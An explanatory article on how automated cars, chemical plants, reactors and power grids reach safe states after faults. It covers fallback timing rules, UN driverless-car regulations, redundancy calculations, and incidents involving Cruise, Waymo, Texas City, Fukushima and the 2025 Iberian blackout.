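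BMW's designers set an interval of 200 milliseconds for a working fallback. A monitor running ten times a second gets two samples in that time. If it is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it can only detect a shift of more than four standard deviations from those samples, even if the fallback starts instantly. Statistics over several frames are therefore of little use at this speed. A direct check on a single measurement or command can still work if its sensor and computer are fast enough.

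The car drifting out of its lane had to begin steering back within 0.67 seconds. Detecting a shift of three standard deviations leaves about 0.28 seconds to begin steering, but a shift of two standard deviations takes 0.87 seconds to detect, which is too long. If a driver on a motorway has ten seconds to take over, a detection delay of 3.5 seconds may be acceptable, but at 130 km/h the car travels another 126 m before the takeover request begins.

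A monitor can detect much smaller changes when it has minutes to do so, provided that its sensors take readings often enough. Suppose a temperature sensor gives one independent reading every 20 seconds. A monitor set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 hours would then take about eight minutes to detect a shift of one standard deviation. That would leave only about two of the ten minutes before the slowly filling tank overflows, which is too little for an operator who needs ten minutes to respond.

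A slow monitor can still help against fast harm if it detects unfamiliar conditions before the controller makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose fog changes the camera image enough for a monitor to detect the change after 3.5 seconds. If the car then slows from 20 to 15 m/s, it has about 1.25 seconds more to start braking for an obstacle 50 m ahead. The monitor doesn't have to detect the obstacle, but the fog has to appear several seconds before the obstacle does.

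## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

Once a monitor raises the alarm, the machine needs a safe state that it can reach in time. For many machines that state is a standstill. A dead man's handle, for example, stops the train, which is a good safeguard on open track. But if the train is on fire in a tunnel, stopping leaves the passengers in the smoke, so it is safer to drive out first.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down after a failure without causing harm, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. An airliner in flight must be fail-operational, because it has no safe state until it lands. A parked car can be fail-safe and switch off a broken computer, but a car travelling at 130 km/h must keep steering and braking for about 9 seconds, even just to stop gently in its own lane.

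### How long can a damaged machine keep going?

Under the automotive standard ISO 26262, a car that can't reach a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval must begin "emergency operation" within that interval. Emergency operation is the mode between the reaction to a fault and the safe state. The car must then reach the safe state within a second time limit, the emergency operation tolerance time interval, which is how long it can stay in that mode without unreasonable risk.

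In the BMW design, the fallback must be working within 200 milliseconds of the main channel's failure. It then has to drive the car to a stop, and this emergency operation takes many times longer.

The second limit exists because the fallback can fail too. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a 15-second stop is about one in 2.4 million. During a half-hour drive home, the chance is one in 20,000, which is 120 times higher.

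Airlines have long accepted a similar calculation. A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on the other one. US rules allow routes up to 180 minutes from an airport if the engine type shuts down in flight no more than about 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the second engine has about a one in 17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion, provided that the cause of the first failure doesn't also affect the second engine, as contaminated fuel could.

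### Where may a driverless car stop?

Two sets of United Nations rules now cover this for self-driving cars. A UN vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without such approval, such as the United States.

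Neither regulation by itself binds a car maker yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. For the global regulation, each country has to start its own process to put all or part of the text into national law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. A country can also decline and give its reasons.

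The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", or "minimal risk condition" in older texts, for the stable state a car is meant to reach when it can't continue. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that don't. If the person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

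The rules specify when the car must do this, but not how to do it or where to end up. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes draft guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking spot. The guidance adds no obligations, and the forum won't vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

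This freedom seems right, because the best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. Suppose a car stops in its lane on a motorway just beyond a bend, where drivers behind can't see it until they are 120 m away. A driver at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 163 m to stop, and so would hit the car at about 82 km/h.

At 80 km/h, the car could reach an exit 2 km ahead in 90 seconds. With the failure rate used above, the chance of losing the fallback on the way is one in 400,000. If a car standing in a motorway lane has even a one in 10,000 chance of being hit before help arrives, driving to the exit is 40 times safer. This comparison no longer holds if the car has lost its forward camera and can't detect what is ahead.

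### The 4 m/s² figure

The drafts also contain a figure for braking. In May 2026, an annex table in an amendment to the global regulation listed 4 m/s² beside "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An earlier version on the same site calls the figure a deceleration threshold. The last changes before the vote, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June, still linked deceleration limits to the fallback.

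The figure therefore appears to apply to braking when a car brings itself to a stop, not to emergency braking. A car must still avoid collisions, which can require much harder braking. Under the older lane-keeping regulation, a car should likewise aim for no more than 4 m/s² during an automatic stop, but brake harder if a collision is imminent.

A gentle stop protects people in the vehicles behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h and the front one starts an automatic stop. The driver behind again reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

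| Braking of the front car | Time it takes to stop | Distance it takes to stop | Gap the car behind needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 9.0 s | 163 m | 13.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 6.0 s | 109 m | 54 m |
| 9 m/s² | 4.0 s | 72 m | 90 m |

Many drivers leave a gap of less than 54 m to the car ahead at that speed, so an automatic stop at 6 m/s² could easily cause a crash. But the gentle stop takes 3 seconds longer, and the car's remaining steering and brakes have to work throughout.

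### Stops that nobody has to report

In April 2026, SAE International, an engineers' association, pointed out a limit of the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed, but this category doesn't cover cars that stopped in an unsafe place or got into a conflict with other traffic on the way to stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the SAE paper, the regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place.

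SAE argued that the guidance should ask for no more than the regulation does, and proposed keeping the four reportable cases already in the draft. That is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves a gap in what is reported to the authorities. A car that stops on a level crossing without being hit would count as a success. A collision there might have to be reported as a crash, but near misses are more common and would give an earlier warning.

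Governments are still discussing what "mitigated risk condition" should cover. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, with open questions about the definition and about what a car must do after reaching such a condition. The paper includes collisions among the reasons for a car to seek one. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car caused serious harm when it did so after a collision.

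### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

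Cruise explained in its recall report the following month that the car had moved because its collision-detection software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, the car was supposed to clear the lane so that nobody else would run into it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible, and so is staying still when somebody may be under the car. Choosing between them requires correctly identifying what the car has hit, which this car failed to do. At 7 mph, a car travels 20 feet in about two seconds, so a remote worker could hardly have noticed and stopped it.

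After a collision with an unknown object, standing still seems the better default on a city street. Traffic there is usually slow enough for other drivers to avoid a stationary car, and the car can wait for a person to look at the camera images. On a motorway, standing still could be fatal, so the software would need to account for both traffic speed and uncertainty about the collision.

The case also shows why reporting matters. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the US road safety regulator, which made the crash look like one that a human driver started and the taxi could barely have avoided. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission.

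### Waiting for an answer in the dark

A stop that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when many cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions around the city, some for long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

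Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the workers fell behind. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

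Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they answer 20 a minute. If fewer than that arrive, the cars wait only briefly. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, even though each worker is as quick as before. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

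Each car's caution made sense on its own, since crossing a dark junction is risky and a short wait does little harm. But the engineers had to consider how often all the cars would need help for the same reason. More staff would help, but a company can't keep enough people on duty for the worst hour of the year. It is probably better to let the cars handle dark junctions without help, or to have them leave the affected streets before the queue builds up. A British paper of October 2026, also on the GlobalAutoRegs list, suggests considering rules for how a car must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

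### What happens after a plant trips?

An emergency shutdown ends many hazards at a chemical plant, but operators then have to restart it. During a restart, they take the equipment through temperatures, levels and flows that it rarely reaches at other times, often by hand and with some alarms switched off.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened during a restart. Operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The unit had been down for maintenance, but a plant that shuts down automatically because of a faulty sensor also has to be restarted.

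A more sensitive trip can therefore make a plant less safe. Suppose engineers lower a trip point, expecting to prevent one more accident every 10,000 years, but the new setting also causes two false trips a year. If one restart in 10,000 leads to an accident, those false trips will cause an accident every 5,000 years, twice as many as the lower setting prevents.

Some processes also stay dangerous after they stop. A nuclear reactor's chain reaction can be ended within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. In a reactor with 3,000 MW of heat output, this remaining heat is about 200 MW just after the shutdown. A day later it is about 15 MW, which is enough to boil away 24 tonnes of water an hour. The cooling pumps therefore have to run for days after the shutdown.

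At Fukushima in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, when the earthquake struck, but they still needed cooling to reach a safe state. The earthquake also cut off the outside power supply, so emergency diesel generators ran the cooling pumps. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded the generators and electrical equipment, and over the next few days all three cores melted.

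### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

On an electricity grid, a safe state for one device may be dangerous for the rest. A solar plant can protect its electronics from excessive voltage by disconnecting, but the grid then loses the plant's power and any help the plant gave in controlling the voltage.

On 28 April 2025, disconnections of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the sequence. The power figures are rounded.

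| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, which removes 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing another 725 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 930 MW |
| 12:33:18 to 12:33:21 | The voltage rises sharply, more generators disconnect, and the frequency falls to 48 Hz instead of the normal 50 |
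| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grid collapses |

The second disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the collapse followed within another eight seconds. In those 27 seconds, a person in a control room would have had little chance of finding the cause and choosing a remedy. Restoring the transmission grid took until after midnight in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain.

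The problem was high voltage. The first three steps removed about 2,000 MW of generation, which alone should not have caused a collapse, because the continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. But many of the lost generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy, and that absorption ended when they disconnected. The lines also carried less power, and long lines that carry little power push the voltage up further.

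A small example shows how this becomes a chain reaction. Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at 435, 436 and so on up to 444 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the others by 1.5 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 435, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 436.5. The second plant then disconnects, raising the voltage to 438, and so on until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection added only 0.5 kilovolts, the voltage would stop at 435.5 and nine plants would stay connected. The protective settings are the same in both cases, so an engineer who checked only one plant couldn't tell which would happen.

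The grid's last automatic defence was to disconnect customers. This is the right response when there is too little generation, because it reduces demand to match supply and stops the frequency from falling. But it also reduces the flow through the lines, which raised the voltage further while generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high.

The Spanish government's investigation concluded in June 2025 that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which disconnection was allowed. It also found that conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and that the grid operator had scheduled too few of them to control the voltage. The operator and the power companies each disputed the findings against them.

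Stricter settings would have helped if plants did disconnect too early. They wouldn't be enough by themselves, because even a correct disconnection removes voltage control when the grid needs it most. Plants that adjust their reactive power automatically would make disconnections less likely and less harmful. Requiring plants to tolerate high voltage for longer also gives other controls time to act, though it puts more strain on the plants' equipment.

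### What must a spare be able to do?

If a machine can't stop at once, it needs a backup for everything it uses to reach a safe state. For a car on a motorway, that includes sensing, computing, steering, braking and electricity. A second computer doesn't help if both run on the same battery and the battery fails. The backups can be less capable than the originals, since they only have to stop the car or get it to the next exit, but they must last long enough to do so. That may take 15 seconds for a stop in the lane or 90 seconds for an exit, while a reactor's backup cooling pumps may have to run for several days.

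The benefit of a spare depends mostly on whether it fails independently of the main system. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and each of a car's two systems fails once in 10,000 hours. The table shows what to expect in a year if both systems are always running and the car stops when either fails.

| Arrangement | Cars that lose one or more channels | Cars that lose all control |
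|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Two independent channels, stop within 15 seconds | 7,300 | 0.003 |
| Two independent channels, drive on for half an hour | 7,300 | 0.4 |
| Two channels, stop within 15 seconds, 1 per cent of each channel's failures affect both | About 7,260 | About 37 |

With independent channels and a quick stop, a car somewhere in the fleet would lose control about once in 330 years. If 1 per cent of failures affect both channels, it happens about every ten days. A shorter stop or a more reliable computer then makes almost no difference, and engineers should look for what the channels have in common, such as a connector, a software library or a place where water collects.

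Redundancy is harder to achieve with a learned controller. Running two copies of the same neural network on separate computers protects against a broken chip, but both copies will make the same mistake on the same picture. Using different networks may help less than expected if engineers trained them on similar data. A lidar check based on geometry has less in common with the main controller, so it is less likely to fail in the same way.

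The spare may also have failed already without anyone noticing. Suppose it can break unnoticed at the same rate, and a garage tests it only once a year, after 365 hours of driving. On average, the spare will already be broken in 1.8 per cent of main-channel failures. In the fleet above, this would leave about 66 cars a year without control. Testing the spare before every one-hour trip reduces this to about one car every five or six years, and costs far less than adding a third channel.

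A third channel lets a car follow the majority when two channels disagree about whether to steer left or right. With only two, it can't identify the wrong one. Plants use the same idea to avoid needless trips and the restarts that follow. If a system trips only when at least two of three pressure sensors detect danger, one faulty sensor can't trip the plant by itself. Such a system also misses fewer real dangers than a single sensor would. If each sensor fails to detect a real danger 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the system will miss it about 0.03 per cent of the time.

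All this adds expense, weight and electricity use, and some of the burden falls on other road users. The second channel in the table almost eliminates loss of control, but it doubles the number of cars that stop because something has failed. If those cars stop in a busy lane, some of the benefit disappears. Manufacturers can reduce the number of stops with better parts, or let the car continue to a safer place when the remaining channel is reliable enough.

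A vehicle's backup system has less to do at lower speeds. Braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle stops in 3.5 seconds and 24 m from 50 km/h, compared with 9 seconds and 163 m from 130 km/h. A delivery robot at walking pace stops within about a quarter of a metre, so spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails may be the only backup it needs.

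## What follows for learning-based driving?

A delivery robot at walking pace can simply stop, but a driverless taxi has to make sense of a busy street and also brake within a fraction of a second. Many current designs split this work among layers that run at different speeds.

The slowest layer in the car is often a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on pictures and text that can interpret a handwritten "road closed" sign. A planner proposes a path for the next few seconds and replaces it several times a second. A controller turns the path into steering and braking commands, typically 50 to 100 times a second. Emergency braking may be a separate program that responds to whatever is in front of the car, regardless of the plan.

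Waymo described a division of this kind in December 2025. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slower vision-language part, based on Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning car. Waymo didn't publish a rate for either part, but in DriveVLM, a 2024 design from Li Auto and Tsinghua University, the vision-language model took about 0.4 seconds per answer. Nvidia reported in October 2025 that its Alpamayo-R1 model takes 99 milliseconds to write a short explanation of the scene and plan a path.

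| Layer | Time for one decision | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Remote adviser | Several seconds, here 5 | 69 m |
| Vision-language model (DriveVLM) | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| Reasoning and planning in one model (Alpamayo-R1) | 0.099 s | 1.4 m |
| Controller at 100 commands a second | 0.01 s | 0.14 m |

All of these times except the remote adviser's are computing times. The United Nations rule for lane keeping also allows 0.35 seconds for the brakes to take full effect after a cut-in. Making Alpamayo-R1 twice as fast would save only 0.05 seconds.

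### Which layer may overrule which?

A fast layer has newer information about the road but interprets it less fully. A sensible rule lets any layer make the car more cautious but doesn't let a slower layer cancel a restriction set by a faster one. The vision-language model can make the planner avoid a street, for example, but it can't stop the brakes from responding to an obstacle.

Nvidia presented a similar arrangement in January 2026. Like a Simplex monitor, a safety evaluator decides whether Alpamayo or a simpler conventional system should drive. In Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

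Every layer that can stop the car can also stop it needlessly. If four layers each do so once in 1,000 hours, at different times, the car stops needlessly every 250 hours on average. It also isn't always clear which action is safer, since a car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

Developers disagree about which layer, or which person, should make the final decision. Some want a separate rule-based checker, some trust a single network with a good record, and others keep a human driver responsible.

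### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. They argued that no car can avoid every accident, because another driver may hit it while it is boxed in, but that engineers can define careful driving and build a car that never causes an accident under that definition. They also thought mileage alone couldn't prove safety, since each new software version would need billions of miles of testing.

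RSS has rules for following, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The rule for following gives a minimum distance. Suppose the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

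or zero if the result is negative.

The first three terms are the switching distance of a Simplex monitor for a stationary obstacle. The last term subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must start its response. It then stops in time even if the front car brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 6 and b_max = 9 m/s², the formula gives:

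| Response time | Minimum distance | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 14.1 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 26.7 m | 1.3 s |
| 1.5 s (a surprised driver) | 61.2 m | 3.1 s |

A checker needs almost no computing time to evaluate this, so it can test every path a learned planner proposes, however often engineers retrain the planner.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the 26.7 m gap shrinks to 15.6 m. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the gap grows to 45.9 m, and other drivers will keep moving into it. Supporters reply that regulators and the public can at least use these numbers to argue about how cautiously a car should drive. The industry standard IEEE 2846 now lists the assumptions that such models have to state.

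A more serious problem is that the formula, like a Simplex monitor, can't allow for an obstacle that no sensor detects. Mobileye addresses this by building one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar, so that both would have to miss the same obstacle. That helps as long as the two systems fail for different reasons. Some road rules also depend on what an object means, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus may break the law even if it keeps a safe distance from everything around it.

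### One network, or one responsible driver

Tesla and the British company Wayve prefer to train one network to turn camera images into driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on this, argued in October 2025 that human judgement is too hard to write down as rules. A driver may briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and a rule against crossing the line would prevent that. He also argued that separate programs for perception and planning lose information when one passes its results to the other. On this view, people should judge the car by how it drives, whatever its internal structure.

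The main objection to a driving record is that it can't show how the network will behave in a situation it hasn't met, and every update produces a network with a slightly different record. Developers can answer that they replay thousands of old incidents to the new version before releasing it, and that proofs leave gaps too. Both points are fair, but replaying incidents tests only the problems that somebody has already found.

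Makers of assistance systems keep the driver responsible. Tesla calls its consumer product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A supervising driver can understand a police officer's gesture, knows the local roads, and can be held responsible in court for the result. But supervision tends to weaken as automation improves, and a surprised driver reacts slowly.

One reply is that automatic braking handles the last second before a crash, while the driver deals with mistakes that develop slowly. This division seems reasonable on an ordinary commute, but it can leave the driver legally responsible for a mistake that nobody could have corrected in time. It also doesn't help a taxi company that wants to run cars without drivers.

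### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car.

At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front, and quickly crossed the road between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called 911.

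The NTSB doesn't give the speed at impact. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it below 6 mph and says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

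Those speeds imply a modest difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. The human driver therefore starts braking 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer that is already watching the gap could plausibly start braking that much sooner.

The comparison assumes that the human driver is also travelling at 17 mph. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount for each metre travelled. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped any car travelling at less than about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before it reached her.

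The speed limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact, where it rose to 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone. That is possible, but the NTSB hasn't published the car's speed there, and the car had just come out of a turn, so it may have been going slower.

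NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution, including whether 17 mph was slow enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. It describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026 and had not determined the probable cause.

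A faster computer could have saved a few tenths of a second here, but driving 2 mph slower would probably have prevented the collision. The rule-based approach covers this case because RSS requires a car to slow down where a pedestrian may be hidden. Someone still has to decide how fast a hidden child might run. If the assumed speed is very high, the car will have to drive very slowly past every row of parked vehicles.

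### How many miles are enough?

A single collision can't show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show it. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths falls to 5 per cent when

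n = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that drives about 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That seemed out of reach in 2016, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026. The fleet has grown since July 2025, so the total may now be above 275 million.

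Driving enough miles still wouldn't settle the matter, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies in a crash involving the fleet. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but if that death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's risk stays the same, but Waymo changes its software every few weeks.

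Less serious crashes happen more often, so a fleet can show much sooner whether it has fewer of them than human drivers. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 4 million miles, a fleet would need only about 12 million miles without one to show a lower rate, which takes six weeks at two million miles a week. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. These estimates come mostly from police records and are adjusted for unreported crashes.

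At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By November 2026, the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

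Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Waymo has to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers rarely do. In figures Waymo published in December 2025, which exclude collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's own analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling.

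NPR reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Timothy B. Lee, who runs the newsletter, has also written for Ars Technica, so these may not be two separate checks. Waymo also chooses which human drivers to compare itself with, and an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car.

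Even so, a reduction of 80 or 90 per cent is probably too large for such choices to explain fully. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drive, but they don't show whether the cars have a particular unsafe behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus in this state from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a television station showed video of the incident.

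Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features did no harm until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

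No amount of driving before the faulty release in August could have revealed this problem. Waymo had completed its first 100 million miles by July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later links to the fault |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
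| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

The correction took 56 days from the first known incident. That is quick for a car recall, but the fleet was driving two million miles a week and covered about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Collision statistics would have revealed this fault very slowly. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, the 19 passes that the Austin school district had documented by late November would cause 0.002 collisions on average. Counting violations detects this kind of fault long before anyone is hurt, provided that something records them, as cameras on the buses did in Austin.

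The district didn't want to wait for a software fix, so on 20 November it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while students were boarding and leaving buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A pause would have stopped Waymo's service for about eight hours every school day, but it would have worked regardless of what was wrong with the software.

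Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more incidents in November, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 20 violations by 1 December and that the total had reached 24 by the middle of January.

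### The remote worker's answer

One of the January violations had a different cause. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the encounter from video.

The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

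The decision was not urgent, because the car was already stopped with no passenger to delay, and the bus would have retracted its stop arms once the students were aboard. A slow layer overrode a faster layer's cautious response, which the rule about vetoes would forbid. Under that rule, the remote worker could have told the car to stay stopped, but not to pass a bus whose signals the car's software had flagged as possibly on.

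Such a rule would cause delays elsewhere, even longer than those in the San Francisco power cut. If remote workers could never release a stopped car, some cars would stand in the road until somebody came to collect them. The rule could be limited to situations where waiting does little harm and a wrong answer could kill a child, such as beside a school bus.

The car could also have asked a second remote worker, because it had time. If each worker is wrong once in 100 answers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both workers would be looking at the same camera images.

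Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so human drivers were no better. But unlike a human driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software affects the whole fleet. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Peña claims that the updated software does better than human drivers. Nobody outside the company can check either claim properly without knowing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered.

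### Did the fix work?

In November 2026, the federal regulator opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

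Knowing that "most" of the incidents came after the correction doesn't show whether the monthly rate rose or fell. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete. If the regulator's count also covers the six months after that, three-quarters of the incidents would fall in the later period even if the correction had done nothing. A share just over half would mean the monthly rate fell by about two-thirds, while a share of nine in ten would mean it tripled.

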